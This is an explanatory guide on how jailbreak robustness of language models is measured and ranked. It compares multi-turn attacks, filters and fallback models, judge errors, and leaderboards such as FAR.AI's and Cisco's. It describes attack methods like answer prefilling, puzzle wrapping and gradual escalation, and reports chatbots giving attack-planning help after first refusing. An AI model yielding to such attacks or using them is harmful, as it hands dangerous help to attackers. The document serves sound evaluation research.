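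The result can also depend on how the tester reaches the system. When a classifier declines a request in the Claude apps, Anthropic automatically switches the user to another model. Through the programming interface (API), the request ends in a refusal unless the developer has turned on a fallback model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, later messages in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour after a switch. If a classifier blocks turn 2 of a five-turn attack on Fable 5, another model such as Opus 4.8 may answer the rest. Those replies belong in a test of the whole product, but not in a test of Fable 5. The API response includes the name of the model that wrote it, so the tester can record the name and separate Fable 5's replies from the fallback model's.

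A classifier can also stop a reply partway through. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, but an attacker can still read it, so the judge should see it too.

Filters can change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches from Fable 5 to a weaker model by about 85%. Tests from before and after the update measured different systems, so a description of the target needs to include the test date.

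Even an ordinary system prompt can change the ranking of two models. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks on seven older open models in their default configuration, then resent them with added system prompts that described a personality and were unrelated to safety. Under one attack, the success rate in the default configuration was 2% on Llama 2 7B and 14% on Llama 2 13B. With a prompt describing a conscientious personality, it rose to 58% on the 7B model and stayed at 14% on the 13B model. Each rate comes from 50 goals, so the models differed by only 6 goals in the default configuration and by 22 with the added prompt.

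Plain harmful requests failed in every configuration, including those with personality prompts. The prompts' effects were also inconsistent. The conscientious prompt raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B by 56 points under one attack, 4 under another and 0 under a third. Park and colleagues therefore write the success rate as a function of the model, the attack and the model's "state", meaning the context it has received before the harmful request.

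A larger test on a single model found a similar spread. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B 100 different system prompts, and the success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. A tester who gave two models different system prompts could therefore easily mistake the effect of the prompts for a difference between the models. A comparison of models should use the same prompts for each, preferably several, while a comparison of products should test each one with the system prompt it normally uses.

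Besides the decoding settings, the tester should report whether reasoning was on. With reasoning on, a model works through a request in writing before it replies, which can help it detect the attack.

### Twenty-one targets and three attacks

*MT-JailBench* contains the largest published comparison of targets under several multi-turn attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo, X-Teaming and their combination, CrescendoX, on 21 targets. Conversations lasted up to five turns, with 20 interactions per goal, three retries per turn and no restarts. They used the same attacker model and judge throughout.

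| Target | Reasoning | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 21.4% | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 25.2% | 32.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | yes | 28.3% | 23.3% | 65.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | yes | 36.5% | 39.6% | 52.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | yes | 42.1% | 37.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | no | 48.4% | 46.5% | 78.6% |
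| Grok 4.1 Fast | yes | 49.7% | 62.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | no | 57.9% | 47.8% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | no | 58.5% | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | no | 62.9% | 67.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no | 63.5% | 56.0% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | yes | 64.8% | 73.0% | 82.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | no | 64.8% | 59.8% | 89.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | yes | 65.4% | 57.9% | 88.7% |
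| Llama 3 70B | no | 68.6% | 74.2% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 73.0% | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 3 30B | no | 74.2% | 62.4% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | no | 78.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | no | 87.4% | 96.2% | 99.4% |

The targets rank in a broadly similar order under Crescendo and X-Teaming, with a rank correlation of about 0.87, but 28 of the 210 pairs of targets switch order between the two. Many of these switches are small enough to be due to chance.

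Zhang and colleagues call the rates "system-level measurements" because the closed models may have had filters that the downloadable ones did not. The table therefore mixes bare models with deployed systems. Newer models have replaced many of those tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so how the rates vary between attacks is now more useful than the rates themselves.

### Testing whether the gap changed

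GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are one of the pairs that change places. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of goals out of 159, with approximate 95% intervals calculated by the Wilson method, which works better than simpler ones for rates near zero:

| | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40 goals, 25.2% (19.1 to 32.4%) | 52 goals, 32.7% (25.9 to 40.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 goals, 30.8% (24.2 to 38.4%) | 5 goals, 3.1% (1.4 to 7.1%) |

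To test a gap between two rates, the tester can divide it by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance:

```
SE(rate) = √[rate × (1 − rate) / n]
SE(gap)  = √[SE(rate 1)² + SE(rate 2)²]
z        = gap / SE(gap)
```

By the usual standard, a gap is clear if z is above about 2 or below about −2. This calculation assumes that the goals are independent and that the results on the two targets are unrelated.

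| | Gap | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo: Sonnet 4.5 higher | 9 goals, 5.7 points | 5.0 points | 1.1 |
| X-Teaming: GPT-5 higher | 47 goals, 29.6 points | 4.0 points | 7.4 |
| Change between the attacks | 56 goals, 35.2 points | 6.4 points | 5.5 |

The Crescendo gap could be due to chance, but the X-Teaming gap is far too large for that. The last row tests whether the gap differs between the two attacks. GPT-5's rate was 5.7 points below Sonnet 4.5's under Crescendo and 29.6 points above it under X-Teaming, a change of 35.2 points. The standard error of this change combines the standard errors of all four rates.

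This change is an interaction between target and attack. Without it, the attacks could still differ in strength, but the gap between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 would be about the same under each, and a tester could measure that gap with any of them.

These results show that GPT-5 is less robust than Sonnet 4.5 under X-Teaming and that the gap is different under Crescendo, so there is an interaction between attack and target model. They do not show that the ranking truly reverses, because the two models could be equally robust under Crescendo.

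The evidence of a real reversal is stronger for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. Gemini's rate was 13 points higher under Crescendo (z = 2.4), and Grok's was 22 points higher under X-Teaming (z = 4.0). Of the 28 pairs that swap order between attacks, this is the only one in which both gaps are statistically significant by the usual test. One such result among 210 pairs could occur by chance, so testing these two targets again would be a useful check.

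CrescendoX differs from X-Teaming only in its plans and messages, but it succeeded on 24.5% of goals on Sonnet 4.5, compared with 3.1% for X-Teaming. X-Teaming's plans and messages must therefore account for most of the difference. Switching from X-Teaming to CrescendoX raised the rate on GPT-5 by only 6 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the same pattern as Sonnet 4.5, so something in X-Teaming's messages may trigger Anthropic's filters or the refusals its models were trained to give. X-Teaming was also limited to one of its plans per goal in this test, and another plan might have worked better.

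### Why results for each goal would help

The calculation above treats the results on the two targets as unrelated, but both faced the same 159 goals. A goal that is easy to achieve on one target is probably easier than average on the other, which makes the gap more precise than the calculation suggests. With results for each goal, the tester can count b, the goals achieved only on the first target, and c, those achieved only on the second:

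```
gap = (b − c) / n
SE  = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n
```

The comparison excludes goals that the attacker achieved on both targets or on neither, because they do not help distinguish the targets. Under Crescendo, the number of goals achieved only on Sonnet 4.5 (b) exceeds the number achieved only on GPT-5 (c) by 9, however the successes overlap. If the results on the two targets were unrelated, the attacker would achieve about 12 goals on both, and the standard error would be 5.0 points, as before. But if 35 of the 40 goals achieved on GPT-5 were also among the 49 achieved on Sonnet 4.5, b would be 14 and c would be 5. The standard error would then fall to 2.7 points and z would rise to 2.1, so the same counts could be evidence of a real difference.

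The same method can test for an interaction, which is a change in the gap between two targets from one attack to another. For each goal, the tester calculates the difference between the two targets' results under each attack, then subtracts one attack's difference from the other's. The average of these values over all goals is the change in the gap, and its standard error comes from how much the values vary between goals.

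Per-goal results also show when two success rates cover different goals. Some percentages in the *MT-JailBench* table cannot come from 159 goals. For example, GPT-5's 38.71% under CrescendoX matches 60 successes out of 155, so four goals are probably missing from that run. The missing goals are too few to matter much here, but a tester with the per-goal results could compare targets only on the goals that both completed.

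### Three Anthropic models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 goals. It used only single-turn attacks, but its comparison of closely related targets raises problems that also affect multi-turn tests.

All three targets were tested with two of the attacks, tree search (TAP) and persuasive rewriting (PAP), and the five-judge panel judged the results. The table's shares of goals with a reply are calculated from the published counts and rates.

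| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Average of the two | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Goals with a reply, tree search | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| Goals with a reply, persuasion | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| Tree search, goals with a reply only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, goals with a reply only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

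The newest model, Fable 5.1, had the highest average attack success rate. This is entirely due to persuasion, because tree search succeeded on only 18 more goals against Fable 5.1 than against Opus 4.8, a difference that could easily be chance. Fable 5 had the lowest success rate under both attacks.

Of the two older models, Fable 5 had a lower attack success rate than Opus 4.8 under both sets of judges. The first version of the study, from June 2026, used three judges and counted an attack as successful if a majority agreed. Its tree-search rates were higher than those in the revised version, at 11.51% for Opus 4.8 and 6.10% for Fable 5. In the revised version, which used five judges, Fable 5 had the lowest average rate of the three models however many judges had to agree. Fable 5.1 had the highest rate when at least three judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8's was slightly higher when one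 or two votes were enough.

### A different attacker for the newest model

Fable 5.1's last place is hard to interpret because the model faced a different attacker from the other two. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in one round, using a version of Qwen3 32B with its refusals removed. He tested Fable 5.1 some months later, using a similarly modified version of the newer Qwen3.8 27B. If the newer attacker writes more persuasive messages, Fable 5.1 would look worse than Fable 5 even if the two were equally robust.

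Franco acknowledges this but argues that the attacker is unlikely to explain the whole gap. One argument is that a stronger attacker should help both attacks about equally, whereas Fable 5.1 did far worse than Fable 5 only under persuasion. But an attacker that writes better could help persuasion more, because a persuasion attack with a single attempt depends entirely on how well the attacker writes that message, while a tree search can discard weak attempts.

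When goals without a reply are left out, the study's success rates under tree search are 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1, which is about a quarter higher. These figures contradict the same argument's claim that the difference is "exactly zero".

Franco also points out that Fable 5.1 was safer than Fable 5 on child-safety goals under tree search (5.5% against 10.2%), which a stronger attacker would not explain. This result is good evidence that the target models differ, but it does not show how much of the persuasion gap comes from that difference.

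The in-loop judge for tree search also changed, from Qwen3.7 Max for the two older models to the attacker model for Fable 5.1. The five-judge panel confirmed 94% of the replies flagged on Fable 5.1, compared with 60% on Fable 5 and 54% on Opus 4.8. The attacker model may therefore have been a stricter judge and missed some real successes, which would make Fable 5.1 look safer. Qwen3.7 Max may have ended some searches early by accepting weak replies, which would make the older models look safer. The change of judge could therefore have biased the comparison in either direction.

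Retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker and in-loop judge would remove both problems. For now, the study supports the claim that Fable 5 is more robust than Opus 4.8 under these two attacks, but gives much weaker evidence about where Fable 5.1 ranks.

### Leaving out goals without a reply

Fable 5 often returned an empty reply, which can never count as harmful. To see how much this affected the ranking, Franco recalculated each rate using only the goals for which the target had replied:

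```
rate among replies = confirmed successes / goals with a non-empty reply
```

For Fable 5 under tree search, 393 successes divided by about 4,035 goals with a reply gives 9.74%. The other five rates also imply denominators that fit the study's overall reply rates of 91.0% for Opus 4.8, 56.1% for Fable 5 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1.

On this measure, Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 under tree search almost disappears. Franco concludes that the lead mostly reflects how often Fable 5 declines to reply. Under persuasion, the three models' results still differ widely.

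The recalculated rates, which exclude empty replies, are a poor basis for comparing deployed systems. When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request before any output, the API returns an empty reply. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have these classifiers, but Anthropic does not list Opus 4.8 among the models that do. Some of the empty replies were therefore probably successful defences, though technical errors can also produce them. Excluding them can make a filter appear to raise the success rate. Suppose two targets each stop 95 of 100 attacks. One refuses all 95 in words, and the other blocks 50 with a filter and refuses 45 in words. Both have a success rate of 5%, but the second target's rate rises to 10% if only attacks that received a reply are counted.

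The recalculation also compares the models on different goals. Franco describes the persuasion results as covering prompts that all three models answered, but each model's rate covers the goals that model answered. If Fable 5's filter blocked the requests that every model handles well, its remaining requests would be harder to defend against. A better comparison would use only the goals that all three answered, though the attacker's messages could still differ between targets.

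To support a claim about a deployed system, the tester should count blocked and empty replies as failed attacks, as Helm and colleagues do. The tester should repeat calls that failed for technical reasons. A claim about the model alone requires a test without the filter. The success rate with blocked and empty replies excluded can still help explain why two systems differ, as long as the tester records whether each empty reply came from a filter.

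A change in filters could also explain part of the difference between the two Fable models. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.1 wrongly block fewer requests than those on Fable 5 did at launch, which fits Fable 5.1's larger share of replies.

### The mix of goals

The Anthropic models also had different weaknesses. Under tree search, the success rate on cybersecurity goals was 11.4% for Opus 4.8, 0.6% for Fable 5 and 1.1% for Fable 5.1. Under persuasion, the rate on goals about crime and economic harm was 4.9% for Opus 4.8, 0.5% for Fable 5 and 15.7% for Fable 5.1. Averaged over both attacks, Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, while Fable 5 did worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

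The overall ranking of two models can therefore depend on how many goals each category has. Under tree search, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 over all 7,826 goals. If each of the ten categories counts equally, Opus 4.8 does slightly worse, with an attack success rate of 8.4% compared with 7.8% for Fable 5.1. The right weighting depends on the purpose. For example, a company that runs a coding assistant would have reason to give cybersecurity more weight than misinformation.

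### Thirty attacks and ten targets

A test with two or three attacks can miss most of a model's vulnerabilities. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that turns published attack papers into working code. They used it to run 30 attacks, five of them multi-turn, on ten targets. Every test used AdvBench goals and the same GPT-4o judge.

The average attack success rate on GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. Six attacks never succeeded, including TAP, which had reached 86% on GPT-4o when Fang and colleagues reproduced its original test. Testing with only those six would have made GPT-5.1 appear completely robust.

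The downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average attack success rate, 9.1%, and half of the attacks never succeeded on it. But the Mousetrap attack, which hides the request in a multi-step puzzle, reached 82%, and another, which presents the request as part of a crime report, reached 51%. These two attacks account for almost half of the model's average. By contrast, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate of at least 50% under all 30 attacks.

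The most effective kind of search also depended on the target. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their messages using the target's replies averaged a 71.5% success rate, compared with 45.0% for attacks that sample many candidates and keep the best. On GPT-5.1, the revising attacks averaged only 26.8%, and the sampling attacks 50.9%. A comparison using only revising attacks would therefore favor GPT-5.1 by about 45 points, while one using only sampling attacks would slightly favor GPT-4.

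Fang and colleagues ran each attack with the settings from its own paper, so the budgets differ between attacks. The grid is therefore better for comparing targets under one attack than for comparing attacks on one target. The averages for the two kinds of search also cover different numbers of attacks, and those attacks wrap the request in different ways, so the kind of search may not fully explain the reversal.

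### Mean, maximum and profile

A tester with results from several attacks can summarise them in different ways. The mean estimates how often an attacker would succeed after choosing one of the tested attacks at random. The maximum estimates how often an attacker would succeed after learning which attack works best on that target. The two can lead to different conclusions, as these results from *MT-JailBench* show:

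| | Mean of three attacks | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5 | 32.2% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 39.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 42.8% | 52.2% |

Sonnet 4.5 is clearly more robust than GPT-5 by mean attack success rate, but the 8-point gap between their maximum rates could be due to chance. Qwen 3.5 Flash looks slightly better than Qwen 3.5 Plus by the mean, though that difference could also be due to chance, and it does clearly worse by the maximum.

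The mean depends on which attacks the tester includes. *Jailbreak Foundry* includes two variants of the JAIL-CON attack, which reached 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. Without them, the model's mean would fall from 29.5% to 25.0%. Adding weak or outdated attacks would also lower the mean, although the model would be no safer. Testers can partly correct for this by averaging the variants of each attack first, so that each attack counts once.

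The maximum does not fall when the tester adds weak attacks, and it is closer to what a determined attacker could do. But it rises with the number of attacks, partly by chance. Suppose a target's true rate is 30% under each of 30 attacks and each test uses 159 goals. If the errors are independent, the highest measured rate will be about 37% on average. To avoid this bias, the tester can use half of the goals to find the strongest attack on each target and the other half to measure that attack's success rate. The tester also has to run the same attacks on every target, because a target that faces more attacks will tend to have a higher maximum.

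An attacker who tries several attacks on the same goal may reach more goals than the best single attack does. Based on the published counts, an attacker who used both Crescendo and X-Teaming would reach between 49 and 54 goals on Sonnet 4.5, and between 52 and 92 on GPT-5. The lower figure applies if the stronger attack also reached every goal that the weaker one did, and the higher figure if they reached entirely different goals. GPT-5 would probably do worse, but the ranges overlap slightly, so the results for each goal would be needed to determine which model does worse.

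A tester can avoid choosing between these summaries by reporting the full profile, a table with the rate for every target and attack. The table also shows which comparisons do not depend on the choice of summary. In about 80% of the pairs of targets in *MT-JailBench*, one target did at least as well as the other under all three attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate under every attack, so any sensible average would rank it first. For pairs whose order changes with the attack, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, the tester can report which target did better under each attack without naming an overall winner.

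A profile of success rates is harder to use when someone has to pick one model. They can summarise each profile as a single number, chosen according to the attacker they are worried about. The maximum success rate across attacks suits a public system that skilled attackers can study for weeks. If the operator knows which attacks people usually try, a mean weighted towards those attacks is more suitable. The tester should choose the summary before seeing the results, because success rates vary so much between attacks that some summary will often favour a particular model.

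### Attacks tuned on one target

Giving every target the same attacks can still be unfair if someone developed those attacks on one of the targets. Suppose an attack has ten variants, with success rates spread evenly between 20% and 50% on each of two equally robust targets, but different variants work best on each target. A tester who picks the best variant for the first target will measure 50% there and, on average, about 35% on the second.

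This could have affected CrescendoX, because Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the target when they tested which parts of the attacks worked best. CrescendoX did worse than Crescendo only on the two Claude models. If the researchers had chosen the parts by testing on a Claude model, the attack might have been different and the gap between Claude and the other targets smaller. The good results on 18 targets that played no role in the choice show that the tuning was not specific to GPT-4o, but it may not have suited every target equally.

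*Jailbreak Foundry* has a similar imbalance. For 28 of the 30 attacks, Fang and colleagues checked their code by reproducing a published result on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. If their success rate was more than 10 percentage points below the published one, they used an AI agent to find and fix errors in the code. Settings and repairs that suit those two models may not suit others. Mousetrap, the most successful attack on GPT-OSS-120B, was one of the two exceptions, and its published result was on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is only one case, but attacks developed on a wider range of models might expose more weaknesses in the targets that now look strongest.

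A tester can handle this in two ways. They can tune every attack on models outside the comparison, preferably from several developers, and then leave it unchanged, which estimates how well each target resists an attacker with a ready-made method. Or they can tune the attack separately on each target, with the same number of target calls and the same rules for choosing the best version, to estimate how well each target resists an attacker who studies it first. In both cases, the final test needs goals not used for tuning, and the tester should report the calls used for tuning alongside the search budget.

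## Checking a published robustness ranking

A published ranking of models hides most of these choices behind a single score. A reader who wants to rely on the ranking can look for them in this order:

1. Which goals did the testers use, and do they match the harms the reader cares about?
2. Did they test the model alone or the system with its filters, with which settings, and on what date?
3. Which attacks did they run, and did anyone adapt them to some of the ranked models but not others?
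4. How many attempts did each attack get per goal, and how much searching came before the test?
5. Which judge decided what counted as a success, and how often is it wrong on each model?
6. Which gaps between models are too large to be due to chance?
7. What do the publishers claim, and does the test support it?

An undisclosed detail matters if a plausible answer could change the order of the models.

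### Three rankings from 2026

Testers answered these questions differently in three comparisons published in 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks four models by the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak. Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 closed models for Cisco in *Proprietary Problems*. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that also gives models credit for answering harmless requests.

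| | FAR.AI, July | Cisco, May | Safety Index, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 360 requests about mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks | A curated set covering many kinds of harm | Harms with no legitimate use, plus harmless requests |
| Targets | Hosted models with their filters | Hosted models with no added system prompt or filter | Hosted models with their filters, downloadable models without |
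| Attacks | 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques | Single prompts and adaptive conversations | Common adversarial techniques |
| Score | Cost of finding one reliable attack | Share of attacks that succeed | Weighted mean of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones |

Only Cisco's test includes an attacker that adapts to the target's replies, and none of the three headline scores is an ASR per goal.

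### What it means that a model "held"

FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer chose another 500. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the goals in one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). To save money, FAR.AI tried each attack on 8 goals per domain, retested the promising ones on 24 others, and used all 72 only for attacks that passed the retest.

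| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol counted as having "held" because none of the 1,500 attacks succeeded on 75% or more of the goals in any domain. An attack that succeeded on 40% of the goals would not have changed that result, although someone with a single harmful request might need only one success. When FAR.AI repeated each direct request ten times without using an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol fulfilled one cyber goal.

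A finite search also leaves room for universal jailbreaks that it missed. If a share p of all possible combinations were universal, the chance of finding none in n random draws would be (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three:

```
largest share consistent with finding none in n draws ≈ 3 / n
```

If none of 1,000 sampled combinations is a universal jailbreak for a model, the upper limit on the share that are is 0.3%. FAR.AI puts the number of possible combinations at more than 100 million, so if the 1,000 were representative, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist for that model.

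FAR.AI uses this limit to calculate a lower bound on the expected cost of an attack. If 0.3% of combinations succeed, an attacker would have to try about 333 on average, and FAR.AI multiplies that number by the cost of testing each one. But 333 is an average, and about a quarter of attackers would succeed within their first 100 tries.

The $14,200 bound is hard to interpret, but it is better read as a common ceiling on what the test could measure than as a separate estimate for each model. By FAR.AI's formula, the bound should differ between models with different prices and fall when the attacker screens out weak attacks cheaply. Instead, it is the same for both models in every domain, with or without screening. It is also the same for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where neither had a universal jailbreak.

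The size of the gap between the models is therefore less certain than their order, which stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is FAR.AI's total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, but the $14,200 comes from a different calculation. The calculation that assumes screening gives median costs across the five domains of $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The $14,200 ceiling is 87 times the first figure and 36 times the second, so the "over a hundredfold" in the announcement depends on the method.

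### Errors that the threshold magnifies

Judge errors matter more here than in an ordinary ASR because an attack has to pass a high threshold. FAR.AI's automated judges missed 23.6% of the successes that human labelers identified. At that miss rate, and with few false positives, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of goals for its measured rate to average 75%. In biology, the judges missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that always worked would have an average measured rate of only 67%.

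This could help explain why no model in the final ranking had a universal jailbreak in biology, though filters probably explain more of it. Grok 4.5's interface blocked more than 80% of direct biology requests before the model could reply, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's blocked nearly all of them. An older model, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks in biology, so the judges could detect at least some of them.

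FAR.AI argues that the judges' error rates were similar enough across models for the comparison to be valid. Its evidence on missed successes comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, where the judges missed 24.7% and 23.0% of real successes. People also read 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the models for which no universal jailbreaks were found, but they found no real successes and so could not measure the miss rate. Still, a high miss rate is unlikely to explain the difference between finding no universal jailbreaks and finding several hundred.

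The human check may also make the judges look slightly too accurate. Labellers re-examined only the 84 responses on which they had disagreed with the judges, and some of these disagreements disappeared. Re-examining the responses on which they had agreed could only have revealed more judge errors.

In the first round, FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the two models that resisted the attacks had the less favourable setting, which strengthens the result.

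### Where the announcement goes too far

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. The technical report does not support this, because an attack had to work in only one domain to count towards the $58, and none was universal in biology.

The announcement is more cautious about the two strongest models, calling their result "not a certificate of safety" and noting that FAR.AI left out some kinds of attack. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI has also said that the test deliberately excludes attackers who revise their message after a refusal and try again.

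Such attackers may well succeed where the fixed attacks failed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused at first and later gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. These reports show only that jailbreaks are possible, which does not contradict the ranking, but they do mean that "held" cannot be read as "cannot be jailbroken".

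The same testers had also previously helped the developers of the two models that withstood the attacks. FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce them. As a result, these companies' newer models may be more robust in general, or especially robust against the kinds of attack FAR.AI tends to use. A test by a different team would help distinguish between these explanations.

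### Cisco's single prompts and conversations

Conley and Chang sent each of 15 models 2,006 single prompts and also attacked them in conversations. The two tests ranked the models very differently:

| | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
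| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had nearly the same attack success rate on single prompts, but in multi-turn conversations Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of the 15 models and Grok had the highest.

Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn results do not reliably predict multi-turn ones. The data support this for their two tests but do not isolate the effect of extra turns. If the goals, attempts and scoring were the same, an attacker in a conversation could open with the single prompt and do at least as well. Yet all three Nova models had much lower attack success rates in conversations, so the tests must differ in other ways. For instance, the single prompts use techniques such as impersonation and paraphrase, while the conversations use others, such as role-play and gradual escalation.

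The unit of counting also differs. The published rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, and the conversation test covers 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 11.2% per attack could mean that as few as 11% of conversations contained a success, if the successes were concentrated in the same conversations, or as many as 54%, if each occurred in a different one. Without results for each conversation, a reader cannot compare this rate with the ASR per goal in other studies.

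Conley and Chang calculate their intervals as if every attack were independent, which gives GPT-5.4 a margin of about 4 percentage points either way. If the attacks in a conversation usually succeed or fail together, the effective sample is closer to 97 conversations per model and the margin is almost 9 points. The five models between 12.2% and 13.5% can't be ranked with either margin. Even Nova 2 Lite's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 could be due to chance.

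The study does not answer several of the seven questions. Conley and Chang do not name the attacker model or give a limit on turns. They take the success labels from Cisco's existing data and say that how people and automated judges produced those labels is outside the study's scope. They chose the prompts partly for their high success rates but do not say on which models. If those models included some of the 15, this selection would have made the attacks look stronger on those models.

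The clearest result comes from Grok 4.1 Fast. Turning reasoning on cut the attack success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%, with the same test and the same underlying model. A ranking that lists a model without its reasoning setting could therefore misstate that model's rate by more than the gap between most entries.

### A score that includes harmless requests

Artificial Analysis combines five evaluations in its Safety Index. One tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Others draw on existing test sets such as *FORTRESS* (2025), which pairs each of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts with a harmless version. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives refusals more weight.

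This stops a model from coming first by refusing everything, but it makes the order depend on the weight. Suppose that model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. In a simple weighted average:

| Weight on refusing harmful requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 88.7 | 91.7 |
| 80% | 92.4 | 91.0 |

Model A gives harmful answers one fifth as often as model B, but ranks below it at the lower weight. A model can also rise in the index by answering more harmless requests, even if it is no harder to jailbreak. Someone interested in jailbreaks should therefore look at the adversarial evaluation alone.

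Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces and runs downloadable models locally without safety classifiers. It aims to simulate what a motivated person could get from each model, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. The index therefore supports claims about what such a person could obtain, but not about which developer trained its model to refuse best.

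Artificial Analysis also separates refusals written by the model from requests that the interface blocked, which helps with this second question. Developers differ in how much they block. In FAR.AI's tests, Claude Fable 5's interface blocked every direct request in all five domains before the model could reply, so those requests don't show how the model itself would have answered. GPT-5.6 Sol's interface blocked most direct requests about biology and cyberattacks, but at most a fifth in the other three domains.

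### When one attack decides the result

In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, a study for FAR.AI, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The model gave harmful help in response to 0.3% of direct requests. The rate rose to as much as 99.4% when the attacker supplied the opening of the model's answer, using the same short text every time.

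Suppose a ranking uses ten attacks. One has an ASR of 99.4% against a model, and the other nine do no better than direct requests, at 0.3%. The model's mean ASR is then about 10%, and its maximum is 99.4%. If the ranking leaves out the strongest attack, the mean and maximum are both 0.3%, and the model looks almost perfectly safe. Both versions of the ranking could report every number correctly.

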